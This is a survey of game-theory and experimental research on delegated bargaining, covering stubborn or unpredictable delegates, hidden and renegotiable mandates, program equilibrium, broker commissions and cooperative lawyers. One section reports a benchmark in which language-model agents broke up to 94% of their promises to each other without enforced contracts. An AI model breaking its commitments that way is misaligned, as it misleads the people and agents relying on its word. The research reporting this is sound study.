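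Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, describes a case in which delegation by both sides can leave everyone worse off than if they had never negotiated. In the model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. A citizen's utility is the total amount of the public good plus θ times the logarithm of her nation's private good, so a citizen with a higher θ cares more about the private good.

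In each nation a principal, such as a decisive voter, chooses a citizen to negotiate. He gets a fixed wage, so he bargains according to his own tastes. What matters is how much authority he has if the talks break down:

- With low authority, he reports the failure to his principal, who then decides how much of the public good her nation will provide.
- With high authority, he makes that decision himself, and the principal can't overrule him.

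High authority lets a principal threaten the other nation by sending a delegate who cares less about the public good than she does. If talks broke down, he would provide little of it. This makes a breakdown worse for the other nation's delegate, who concedes more to avoid it. The other nation ends up providing more of the good, and hers provides less. But both principals have the same incentive, so both send such delegates.

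In Segendorff's numerical example, both principals have a θ of 0.2:

| Arrangement | θ of each negotiator | Resources spent on the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals bargain directly | 0.2 | 90% | 1.3395 |
| Delegates with low authority | 0.28 | 86% | 1.3268 |
| No bargaining | – | 80% | 1.2781 |
| Delegates with high authority | 0.5 | 75% | 1.2227 |

Delegates with high authority still reach an agreement, and one that is good by their own standards. With a θ of 0.5, each would have spent only half his nation's resources on the public good if the talks had failed. But the principals would have spent 80% without any talks. Compared with no bargaining, the principals lose almost as much as they would have gained by bargaining directly.

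Low authority prevents this outcome. A principal could always represent herself and do at least as well as she would without a deal, so in equilibrium both principals do better than with no bargaining. But at least one of them still does worse than if both had represented themselves.

In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to give their delegates, and both give all of it. Each wants her own delegate to be able to threaten the other side, even though the threats end up hurting at least one of the principals.

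How much this matters in practice depends on whether a principal can be stuck with her delegate's decision after negotiations break down. In Segendorff's example, a population knows it could overturn a president's decision only through mass protests that would cause a damaging political crisis. A government that can easily replace its negotiator is closer to the low-authority case. Segendorff also concedes that the results depend on which utility function is used.

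### How the voting rule changes the waste

With more than two parties, the voting rule affects both whom principals send and which deals go through. Harstad found that districts choose reluctant representatives under large-majority rules and enthusiastic ones under small-majority rules. Both biases can be wasteful, because reluctant representatives block good projects and enthusiasts approve bad ones.

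If districts sent honest representatives, unanimity would be the best rule in Harstad's model. The parties can compensate one another with money, so everyone would agree to a project exactly when its total benefits exceeded its costs. A smaller majority would approve too many projects because it could ignore the losses of those outside it.

Strategic delegation reverses the problem with unanimity. To see by how much, suppose every district initially values a project at 1, but its cost may then turn out to be up to 5 higher or lower than expected, with every amount equally likely. Then 60% of projects are worth doing. With some further assumptions, Harstad's formulas give the results below. (District-specific shocks spread the values over a range of 3, the majority can tax each outsider by at most 2, and a rejected proposal halves the value of a later agreement.)

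| Votes needed | Approved with honest representatives | Average bias of the representatives chosen | Approved with those representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67.5% | 2.25 in favour | 90% |
| Two-thirds | 65% | 0.5 against | 60% |
| Practically all | 60% | 4 against | 20% |

With these numbers, two-thirds is the ideal rule because the representatives' slight reluctance exactly offsets the majority's tendency to ignore the minority. The ideal rule changes with the numbers. For example, if the majority can tax outsiders more heavily, districts become keener to join it and choose more enthusiastic representatives, so the required majority should be larger.

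Harstad suggests that this could help explain why the European Union's Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, is reputed to be more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. But the Council's members are national ministers, who may have other reasons to resist giving up power.

Ministers' domestic jobs could make them more honest representatives. A district that appoints a biased minister to gain an advantage in international talks also has to live with that minister's decisions at home. Harstad finds that if the harm from those decisions is great enough, districts choose representatives much like themselves, and unanimity works well again.

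*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reaches a compatible result for commitments rather than preferences. In the model, parties can declare a minimum they will vote for, and each declaration binds with some probability. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium that wastes value, whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient, probably because a majority can leave out a stubborn party.

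### Delegates who are keener to agree

Delay can also destroy value, and a delegate who wants a deal more than his principal does can sometimes prevent that delay. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2020) models a leader who doesn't know what an agreement would cost to carry out and a diplomat who does. A foreign government makes all the offers, and before each one the leader decides whether to let the diplomat respond or take over herself. The diplomat benefits from a deal only if he makes it himself.

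Negotiations can be long if the diplomat is keener to agree than the leader at some costs but not at others. The foreign government raises its offer gradually, and a diplomat who knows the cost is low accepts early. The government is willing to go slowly because the leader may take over at any moment and would immediately accept terms that give her no expected gain. This slow phase can end only at a cost where the leader and the diplomat want the same thing.

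If the diplomat is keener at every possible cost, there is no such point. Agreement is then immediate in all the equilibria Kosterina considers.

The diplomat settles faster, but he accepts lower offers than the leader would. She may still benefit from using him, because he agrees only when he knows that the cost is low enough, while she would have to guess. But any benefit comes at the start of the talks, and she gains nothing further from having a delegate once they drag on.

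She would often do even better if she could promise never to take over. The foreign government would then have no reason to wait for her, so it would immediately offer enough to satisfy even a diplomat facing the highest cost, up to the full value of the deal.

Kosterina compares the model with the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The talks made little progress while the negotiators' preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's. In 2013 the less extreme Hassan Rouhani became president and appointed Javad Zarif as foreign minister, and the parties signed a deal in 2015. The timing fits the model, but one case isn't enough to separate the effect of new negotiators from everything else that changed in those years.

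### Delegates who are hard to predict

A principal can also gain from a delegate who is no tougher than she is on average. *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) studies delegates whose limits the other side can't predict.

In the running example, suppose the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer represents himself, she asks for 100 and he gains nothing. He could instead send a delegate whose limit is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If the seller asks for 80, she is certain to sell and gains 40. If she asks for 120, she sells only half the time but gains 80 when she does, so she also averages 40. If she chooses 80, the buyer gains 20 and no surplus is lost.

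The buyer would be worse off if his delegate were any less predictable than this. If the delegate's limit were equally likely to be 75 or 125, the seller would expect to gain 35 by asking for 75 and 42.5 by asking for 125, so she would ask for 125. Half the time there would be no sale, and the other half the buyer would pay 25 more than the item is worth to him.

Konrad and Thum let both sides choose unpredictable delegates and find many efficient equilibria in which the buyer does better than without delegation and a deal is just as likely. But Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, note that the original model also has inefficient equilibria, in which the talks may fail.

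Their own version concerns a public good whose quantity is negotiable. The delegate who receives the offer may face either a political cost or a political benefit for each unit he agrees to provide. To be sure of a deal, the other side has to compensate him as if he faced the cost. This makes each unit more expensive, so the other side asks for fewer. In equilibrium the parties always reach an agreement, but they provide less of the public good than would be best for them jointly.

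## Whether the mandate can be seen and kept

A delegate's mandate is the contract, instructions or prompt that tells him what to seek and what to refuse. Schelling's argument for sending a stubborn delegate assumes that the buyer can see this mandate before he makes his offer and that the seller can't secretly change it afterwards.

A mandate is powerful when the other side can see it and it is binding. *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade* (Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap, 2026) studies a seller who faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a buyer whose valuation is private. If the seller can sign visible, binding contracts with a third party, she can achieve exactly what she could by publicly committing to a rule about which prices to accept. But most contracts between principals and delegates are private, and the parties can usually rewrite them.

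### Mandates the other side can't see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts don't change which outcomes can be equilibria in the usual sense, known as Nash equilibria.

The two competing firms with a unit cost of 40 show why. With a visible pay scheme, one owner's profit rose from 400 to 450 when her manager produced 30, because the rival cut back to 15. If the rival can't see the scheme, he has no reason to cut back from 20, and producing 30 earns her only 300. If he cut back to 15 anyway, assuming she had ordered 30, her best secret order would be 22.5, so his assumption would be wrong. The only stable outcome is for each firm to produce 20, as they would without managers.

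Koçkesen and Ok reach the same conclusion for any game in which the two sides move simultaneously and there is only one Nash equilibrium. They point out that this is a serious problem for the 1980s results on managers' pay, which assume visible contracts.

But Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal includes only to motivate her agent or share risk with him can also commit him. For example, a buyer who has never seen a broker's contract may still know how brokers in that trade are usually paid, and what they are likely to refuse as a result.

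### How a hidden order can still work

Bargaining usually involves an offer and then a reply, and such games often have several Nash equilibria. Suppose the buyer can make one offer for the item, in whole numbers. A seller who bargains in person will accept 41, so the buyer offers 41. But in another Nash equilibrium, the seller plans to refuse anything below 90 and the buyer offers 90. Her plan doesn't lose her the sale, because he never offers less than 90.

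But he shouldn't believe her threat, because she would take 41 if he offered it. Game theorists rule out empty threats by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is in its own interest at every point in the game, including points that the parties never reach. In this game, that leaves a price of 41.

Now suppose the seller hires a delegate. She will pay him a small fee if he either sells for at least 90 or turns down a lower offer, and nothing if he sells for less. The buyer knows that he is facing a delegate but can't see the contract. A price of 90 is now credible:

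1. The buyer expects a contract of this kind, so he offers 90.
2. Since he offers 90, the seller has nothing to gain from secretly writing a more lenient contract.
3. If he offered 41 instead, the delegate would refuse, because refusing earns him the fee.

This doesn't contradict Katz, because 90 was already a Nash equilibrium outcome. The delegate only makes the threat behind it believable.

However, the buyer has to be fairly confident that a hidden mandate exists before he will meet it. Offering 90 leaves him with 10, while offering 41 leaves him with 59 if the delegate accepts. He will therefore offer 90 only if he thinks there is at least an 83% chance that the delegate has orders to accept nothing less. If the suspected minimum is 70, a 49% chance is enough. A hidden mandate is thus more likely to work if it is moderate.

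In another equilibrium, the buyer expects any delegate to accept 41, so the seller doesn't hire one. Economists have used several equilibrium concepts to decide which of these outcomes is reasonable.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, described situations in which hidden delegation helps principals even though they could play for themselves. Whether it helps depends on the probability that the other side will observe it, on whether the game can be repeated, and on whether the principal gives the delegate an incentive or a fixed strategy to follow. Koçkesen and Ok, citing this work and Katz's, note that the equilibria with and without a delegate are both "trembling-hand perfect", meaning they survive a small chance of mistakes, so that test can't rule out either.

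Koçkesen and Ok start from sequential equilibrium, in which each party acts in its own interest given its beliefs about what it can't see, and those beliefs have to fit the strategies being played. They prove that, if delegates are cheap enough, a principal can use one to get any Nash equilibrium payoff at least as good as what she would get in person, provided that the other side's plan contains no empty threats.

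They then add a stricter requirement, which they call "well-supported" equilibrium. A buyer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should infer that the delegate has orders to hold out for more than 41, because the seller could have accepted 41 herself without paying for a delegate. With this requirement, the seller always hires a cheap delegate if any better outcome is possible.

The argument depends on the buyer treating the delegate as a deliberate signal. Koçkesen and Ok reply that hiring someone takes too much time and effort to be an accident. But people also deliberately hire brokers for reasons unrelated to toughness, such as being busy or bad at haggling. The model excludes these motives by assuming that the delegate has no special information and does no work beyond making decisions.

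Hiring a delegate is also a vague signal. If a delegate costs 5, hiring one makes sense only if the seller expects a price above 46, but that price could be 47 or 95.

When both sides can sign hidden contracts, the theory predicts even less. Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) again uses sequential equilibrium and finds that hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome in which each player gets more than they could guarantee for themselves. For the sale, that means almost any price between 40 and 100.

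Experiments suggest that people give little credit to commitments they can't see. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), pairs of people divided 100 points. Player A made a demand, then player B did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Before A's demand, B could commit to not looking at it, so that A could no longer count on B to settle for whatever was left.

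| | Average earnings of Bs who committed not to look | Average earnings of Bs who chose to look | Share of Bs who chose to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could see B's choice | 46.3 | 31.2 | 29% |
| A couldn't see B's choice | 21.4 | 33.7 | 82% |

When the commitment was visible, A usually asked for half. When it was hidden, A kept demanding about 60, and the two demands often clashed. Even when the commitment was visible, Bs took time to learn to make it. More than 60% of them chose to look in the first round, but fewer than 15% did by the end of the 15 rounds.

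This experiment had no delegates, and A didn't know whether B had committed, whereas Koçkesen and Ok's buyer knows he is facing a delegate. Fershtman and Gneezy did use delegates and found that responders got a smaller share when proposers couldn't see the delegate's contract. But as Koçkesen and Ok point out, principals there couldn't choose to play for themselves, so the other side could infer nothing from the presence of a delegate. Neither experiment tests the well-supported equilibrium directly, though both suggest that a seller would be unwise to count on it.

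### Mandates the principal can rewrite

Suppose the seller's delegate has orders to hold out for 90, and the buyer offers 60. The delegate calls the seller, who would gain 20 by selling at 60 and nothing by walking away. She cancels the order, giving the delegate part of the gain if his contract requires it. A buyer who expects her to do this has no reason to offer 90.

Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation has no commitment power if the principal and delegate are equally well informed and can renegotiate at any point without cost. This is true even if the other side can see the original contract.

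A cost of renegotiating the mandate restores some commitment. If changing the mandate costs 5, the delegate can credibly refuse an offer of 44, because making that sale would gain the seller and her delegate only 4 between them. Refusing 60 is still not credible. When the buyer makes a single final offer, the commitment is therefore worth about as much as it costs to undo.

*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) studies longer negotiations in which a seller's intermediary can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. Renegotiating takes time, and even a short delay can preserve some of the commitment. The seller always gains from delegating if the parties are patient enough.

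This is surprising, because more patient people lose less from a delay. A likely reason is that refusing an offer doesn't end the talks, so a patient seller and her intermediary can wait for a better offer under the old contract. Bester and Sákovics also find that the gains from delegation are smaller in markets where search is more efficient. If AI agents make it easier to find another buyer or seller, they could reduce the advantage of sending a committed delegate.

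Commitment can also survive because the principal doesn't know what happened in the talks. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives the example of a seller who can see whether her agent has sold an item but not the exact price.

Suppose the delegate takes the item on consignment. He owes the seller 85 if he sells it, and he returns it if he doesn't. He will accept 90, which earns him 5, and refuse 60, which would cost him 25. If the buyer offers 60, the delegate and the seller could both gain by reducing the 85 to 50. But a delegate who had been offered 90 would also want the reduction, because he would then keep 40 instead of 5. The seller expects the buyer to offer 90, so she turns the request down. The buyer knows she will refuse, and so offers 90.

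Gerratana and Koçkesen use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is closely related to sequential equilibrium. They find that commitment survives renegotiation in an ultimatum game like this one but not in every game. In one coordination game, a party to the contract can offer the other party an extra 0.5 whatever the outside player has done. The other party can accept without knowing what the outside player did, so the commitment fails.

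A seller can thus benefit from being unable to check what her delegate tells her. But this also makes it easier for him to cheat her, so she may have to choose between giving him a binding mandate and being able to supervise him.

### When the delegate is software

Software makes a mandate easier to show and easier to change. A seller can give the buyer a copy of her program, but she can't show the buyer a broker's intentions. She can also rewrite a model's prompt by herself in seconds, whereas a broker has to agree to a change in his contract. If she can read the whole conversation, she no longer has the ignorance that protected the consignment contract. And if people routinely use AI agents because they are cheap and convenient, a buyer can't infer anything from her use of one.

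Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses an ideal case in which both premises hold. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing an action, and nobody can alter the programs once they are submitted.

This could prevent the failed talks that result when both principals send tough delegates. Suppose that both instead submit a program with these instructions:

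- If the other program is identical to this one, bargain honestly.
- Otherwise, bargain as a tough delegate would.

The programs match, so the price is 70 and each side gains 30. If the buyer switched to a program that was always tough, there would be no deal. If he switched to one that was always honest, he would pay 95 and gain 5. He therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does the seller.

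Tennenholtz showed that such programs can support a very wide range of outcomes, essentially any that give each player at least what they could guarantee alone. If the programs could specify a price directly, they could support a price of 90 as easily as 70, because the buyer would gain 10 by matching and at most 5 by deviating. The principals must still agree on a program, and that choice determines the price. Literal matching is also fragile, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would treat each other as opponents.

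Economists have studied similar arrangements for contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* distinguishes plain commitments, such as a delegate with irreversible instructions, from conditional ones. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes 2009) models principals who write contracts in a formal language, where each contract can refer to the others. In equilibrium, such a contract generally limits a principal's actions without dictating a single one, much as a minimum price does.

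### Checking a deployed model

A buyer can read a two-line program and know what it will do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in this way. To rely on a model's mandate, a buyer would have to verify at least the following:

- *The weights.* A digital fingerprint can show that a file of weights hasn't changed. The buyer also needs proof that this file, and not some other model, is producing the messages he receives.
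- *The prompt.* He needs all of it, including any instructions from the provider and any text that other software adds during the talks. An extra line that allows the model to take 60 if the buyer seems ready to leave would undo an order to hold out for 90.
- *The user's power to intervene.* If the seller can edit the instructions, replace the model or write to the buyer herself, the mandate lasts only as long as she wants it to.

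Even then, the buyer would know the model's instructions but not how reliably it follows them. He could test a copy by making it thousands of offers, but this would hurt the seller if her real minimum is lower than her asking price. If the prompt tells the model to ask for 90 and take 60 if necessary, a buyer who reads or tests it will offer 60. She would therefore want to prove that the model has a firm limit without revealing anything else.

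A seller's claim to have delegated shouldn't count for much on its own. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could let a third party choose the offer, and responders couldn't check who had chosen it. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it. A seller who says that her AI agent won't let her go below 90 could be lying in the same way.

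A simpler solution would be to keep the binding part of the mandate outside the model. An escrow service could hold the item and release it only for a payment of at least 90. The buyer would then only need to check this short rule and confirm that the seller couldn't cancel it, without inspecting the model's weights or prompt. But the escrow would bind the seller just as well if she did her own haggling, so the commitment wouldn't come from delegating to an AI.

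### Contracts that models negotiate with each other

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts that language models negotiate and software enforces. These contracts commit the two models to cooperate with each other, whereas a stubborn delegate's mandate backs a threat to refuse. The models had no separate principals who could hide or rewrite a mandate.

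In the benchmark CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores zero. The players can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises.

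Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20, each player could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed help. Six models, all released in 2025, played against copies of themselves. Five of them played each board only once under each type of contract.

Without contracts, the models earned 77% of the maximum joint score and broke an average of 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

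In the other conditions, the players could negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before anyone moved. The contracts took three forms:

- *Coded trades.* A separate judge model turned the agreement into a structured list of which squares each player would pay for. Both players had to accept the list, and software then made the payments automatically. A player who couldn't pay scored zero.
- *Natural-language trades.* The agreement stayed in the form of the conversation, and the judge model reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered a proposed move.
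- *Coded points.* The players agreed to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reached the goal, and software enforced the transfer.

Coded trades raised the joint score to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time with no contract. Coded trades raised that rate to 79%, but binding trades in natural language lowered it to 46%.

Natural-language and coded trading contracts were about equally generous, each covering about 2.6 squares per game between the players. The players needed four, so they still had to make further trades during the game. They agreed on 1.4 further trades per game under coded contracts and 0.7 under natural-language ones. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time in the natural-language games and 74% in the coded ones. Wyse and colleagues infer that the models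 relied too heavily on a contract that didn't cover everything they needed.

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded trades raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red should have been able to gain too. If Red takes a shortest path alone, Red scores 70 and Blue scores zero. If Red covered one of Blue's moves and Blue covered two of Red's, Red would score 75 and Blue 65. But to benefit from that deal, Red would have to find a new route across blue squares while negotiating. In 49% of these contracts, the models instead settled for an equal exchange, with each player covering the same number of squares.

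The form of the contract also affected how the models used their bargaining power. Contracts over points on these boards were often very unequal, and in 39% of cases only one player received any points from the other. Red did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

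## Delegates with interests of their own

A seller who appoints a stubborn delegate wants his preferences to differ from hers because the difference benefits her. But most people hire a broker or a lawyer because they lack time or skill, not to intimidate anyone. The delegate has his own interests, and he may settle early to save himself work or drag out a case that he bills by the hour. The principal would remove this difference, and the agency cost it causes, if she could.

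### A broker on commission

Suppose the seller, who values her item at 40, pays a broker 5% of the price. A buyer who would pay up to 100 has offered 60. The broker could haggle further, but he values the time and trouble that would take at 2. If haggling would raise the price to 80, his commission would rise only from 3 to 4, so he takes the 60, even though the seller would have kept 19 of the extra 20.

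At 5%, it takes a price rise of 40 to earn the broker another 2, so he won't haggle for anything less. Once he has an offer above 60, no rise that the buyer could afford is worth his trouble. For the seller and broker together, haggling pays whenever it adds more than 2. (Software has almost no such cost, so an AI delegate needn't have this particular problem, whatever its other loyalties.)

The seller would gladly pay the broker an extra 1 to keep haggling, since he would then break even and she would be 18 better off. But she can't tell whether he haggled or whether the buyer would have gone to 80, so he could take the first offer and claim that the buyer refused to go higher. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. She may also not know how much this broker minds haggling, and one whose cost is 0.5 has reason to claim that it is 2. This problem of hidden characteristics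 is called adverse selection.

A higher commission helps the seller only if haggling raises the price enough. At 10%, a rise from 60 to 80 earns the broker an extra 2, which just covers his cost of haggling. The seller pays him 8 and keeps 72, compared with the 57 she keeps from a quick sale at 5%. But if haggling could add only 10, she would have to offer 20%. She would then pay 14 on a price of 70 and keep 56, so the quick sale is better for her. The higher rate is expensive because she also pays it on the 60 that the buyer had already offered. If she paid 20% of only the amount above 60, she would pay 2 and keep 68.

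Paying the broker a percentage of the whole price can also weaken his bargaining. He earns something from any sale and nothing if the talks fail, so under the Nash solution he bargains as if the item were worth zero, and the price is 50 instead of 70. Ordering him not to sell below 40 wouldn't change this, because removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't affect the Nash solution. Paying him commission only on the amount above 40 would bring the price back to 70, because he would then earn nothing at 40 and would bargain as the seller does.

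### One contract for two purposes

If the seller can count the commission from 40, she can also count it from 60, which makes the broker tougher than she is. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* works out how she should set such a contract when it has to motivate the delegate and impress the buyer at the same time. The model has these steps:

1. The seller publicly offers a contract with a fixed payment, a minimum price and a commission on anything above the minimum. She can't change it later.
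2. The delegate, who alone knows how much he dislikes effort, decides how hard to work.
3. He meets the buyer, learns the most that the buyer would pay, and bargains.
4. The seller sees only the money he brings back. By assumption, he can't hide any of it or make a side deal with the buyer.

The commission rate motivates the delegate but, as with the estate agents in Kirstein's example, doesn't directly affect the price, whereas the minimum does. If the buyer would pay up to *s*, the minimum is *z*, and the delegate wins a share *r* of the difference, the price is *z* + *r*(*s* − *z*). When *r* is one-half, the price is again the midpoint between *z* and *s*.

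The two purposes conflict. A delegate who prepares well wins a larger share, but only of the amount above the minimum. If the buyer would pay 100, raising the minimum from 40 to 60 shrinks that amount from 60 to 40, so the same increase in his share is worth a third less. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* therefore describes incentives and commitment as substitutes. A delegate who finds effort easy gets a higher commission and a lower minimum, which lets him accept more deals.

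In the model's main numerical example, the item costs the seller nothing and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 950, so the average available surplus is 480.

| | Commission has no effect on the buyer | Commission above a visible minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum price | – | 378 |
| Delegate's average share *r* | 47% | 34% |
| Sales that fail | None | 39% |
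| Seller's expected gain | 169.6 | 281.3 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 256.0 | 115.0 |
| Delegate's gain after effort | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Cost of the delegate's effort | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| Surplus lost | None | 75.9 |

The minimum price raises the seller's gain by 66%, mainly at the buyer's expense, and destroys 16% of the surplus. The delegate also makes almost no effort, because the rigid minimum gets the seller a good price and leaves her with little further use for his work.

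She could also post a fixed price instead of using a delegate. With these numbers the best fixed price is 475, which about half of buyers would refuse, so it would earn her about 240 on average. That is more than she would earn through a delegate with no minimum price, but less than through a delegate with one, because he can charge more to buyers who would pay more.

The answer changes if the delegate works at finding buyers instead of haggling with them. In a second example, the minimum is 316 for every delegate, a third of buyers refuse it, and the seller's gain rises from about 74 to 103. The delegate works harder than he would without a minimum. An extra buyer brings the seller the whole price, but the delegate's commission is based only on the part above 316, so the seller pays him more than twice that part and recovers the money by charging him an upfront fee for the job.

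American car dealers seem to use a contract of this type. A salesman typically earns 25–30% of the profit on each car, measured from the manufacturer's invoice price. But the manufacturer later refunds part of the invoice, usually 2–3%, and provides other incentives, so the dealer's true cost is lower. Suppose the invoice is $30,000 and the refund $900. Selling to a customer who will pay at most $29,500 would bring the dealer a profit of $400 before other costs, but the salesman would earn nothing and so has no reason to make the sale. The invoice price therefore works as a minimum. Dealers also have a simpler reason to use it, since it reduces the commission they owe. The 2001 version of *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* acknowledged that its authors knew of no empirical study showing that strategic delegation exists.

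### Estate agents selling their own homes

The evidence is better for a simpler problem, that of brokers who settle too soon. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. An agent who sells her own home gets the full benefit of a higher price, so she has the incentives a client would want her to have.

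Levitt and Syverson found that real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than their clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observable differences between the sales. On a home that would otherwise sell for $300,000, the difference is $11,100. An agent on a 6% commission would earn $666 of that for waiting and working another week and a half, and the client would get $10,434.

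A real estate agent can't accept a low offer without the client's approval. But the client relies on the agent to know whether a better offer is likely, so an agent who wants a quick sale can advise her to accept.

Another possible explanation is that agents own nicer houses, with improvements that the data don't record. That could explain the higher price, but it wouldn't obviously explain the longer time on the market. Agents might also be more patient than their clients, some of whom have to move quickly for a new job. Patience would explain both the price and the wait, and it would mean that some clients wanted the fast sale they got. But Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage. Bad advice would produce that pattern, but it is harder to see why patience would. Agents may also work harder on their own homes. That would still be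 an agency cost, but better-informed clients might not be able to prevent it.

The 3.7% is what clients lose compared with having an agent with ideal incentives. They wouldn't necessarily do better without an agent, since an owner selling alone might get a lower price or find no buyer. Part of the loss is a transfer rather than lost surplus, because when a house sells for less than it could have, the buyer keeps the difference.

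### Lawyers with reputations to protect

Some rewards can lead a delegate to delay agreement, unlike a commission, which can make him hasty. Cai (2000), in *Bargaining on behalf of a constituency*, models a group that elects a representative to bargain with an outsider. The representative and the outsider know what each has to gain and could agree at once. But the representative wants to be re-elected, and he may delay to signal to voters that he is the kind of representative they want.

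In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin accept that lawyers can also gain from prolonging a dispute, but argue that lawyers' separate interests can help hostile clients cooperate.

The analysis starts with a dispute that has no lawyers. Able and Baker are in court over how to divide $100, and each has some information that would hurt their own case. Each can disclose everything or hide the damaging part. If one side hides something, the other has to spend $15 to uncover some of it. The table shows what each ends up with, Able first.

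| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| **Able hides** | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

Able does better by hiding information no matter what Baker does, and the same is true of Baker. So they end up with $35 each when they could have had $50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Real lawsuits have many stages, but in theory cooperation still fails if both sides know which stage is last. Both will hide information in that stage, so neither has a reason to be open in the stage before it, and so on back to the first.

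Able and Baker will probably never meet in court again, but their lawyers will have other cases. A lawyer with a reputation for openness would lose business by hiding documents, so Gilson and Mnookin suggest that clients can commit themselves to cooperating by hiring such lawyers. In their "prelitigation game", each client chooses a lawyer and reveals the choice. If only one client chose a cooperative lawyer, that client can switch before the case begins.

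The option to switch makes it safe to start with a cooperative lawyer. If Baker has hired one too, Able gets $50. If Baker has hired a fighter, Able switches and gets $35, the same as if he had hired a fighter from the start. This is strategic delegation, but here the client wants a *less* aggressive delegate. Able might be tempted to hide a damaging letter, but Baker can trust Able's lawyer not to, because the lawyer has something to lose that Able doesn't.

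The arrangement can fail because lawyers and clients still want different things. Two lawyers might both profit from a long fight, or a client with a lot at stake might persuade a cooperative lawyer to abandon his principles for one case. Gilson and Mnookin think that a law firm may protect a reputation better than a lawyer working alone, although the firm then has to control its own lawyers. They describe cooperation among some elite divorce lawyers in California, but also a widespread view that commercial litigators have become more adversarial. They suggest that the size of the legal market is one factor, presumably because lawyers in a small market meet the same opponents more often.

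### An experiment with law students

Rachel Croson and Robert Mnookin tested the idea on 86 Harvard law students in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* Each student chose a cooperative agent, an aggressive agent, or a mixed agent whose ten moves the student specified in advance. The agent then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. Two cooperative agents earned their principals a total of $5 each, and two aggressive agents earned theirs $3 each. When a cooperative agent met an aggressive one, the cooperative agent's principal earned $1 and the aggressive agent's principal earned $7.

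In the baseline game, 40 students made one choice and had to keep it. The other 46 played the prelitigation game, in which anyone who chose a cooperative agent and faced a different type could switch.

| First choice of agent | Baseline game | Prelitigation game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7 (17.5%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Aggressive | 17 | 6 |
| Mixed | 16 | 5 |

The difference is very large, and the theory predicted its direction. All nine students who could switch agents in the prelitigation game did so. Six chose an aggressive agent and three chose a mixed one.

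The experiment's other measure overstates the effect. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation* reports that 39% of moves were cooperative in the baseline game and 80.4% in the prelitigation game, but the second figure is based on the agents students first chose. After the nine switches, it falls to about 64%, which is still a substantial improvement. Of the 23 pairs in the prelitigation game, 13 ended up with two fully cooperative agents, while a random pair of students from the baseline game would have had about a 3% chance of being fully cooperative.

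However, students in both games acted through agents, so the experiment isolates the effect of revealing the choice of lawyer and allowing a switch, not the effect of having a lawyer. Croson and Mnookin note that the baseline rate of 39% is close to the 42% in an earlier ten-round experiment where people played for themselves, but the payoffs and procedures differed.

The agents also had no interests of their own. Unlike the human agents in the experiment by Schotter et al., they were fixed sequences of moves, so they couldn't run up fees or give in to a client who wanted to use unfair tactics. The students knew exactly how a cooperative agent would behave and could replace it for free. The results are good evidence that people will choose cooperative lawyers under those conditions, but they don't show whether real lawyers' reputations are reliable enough to create those conditions.

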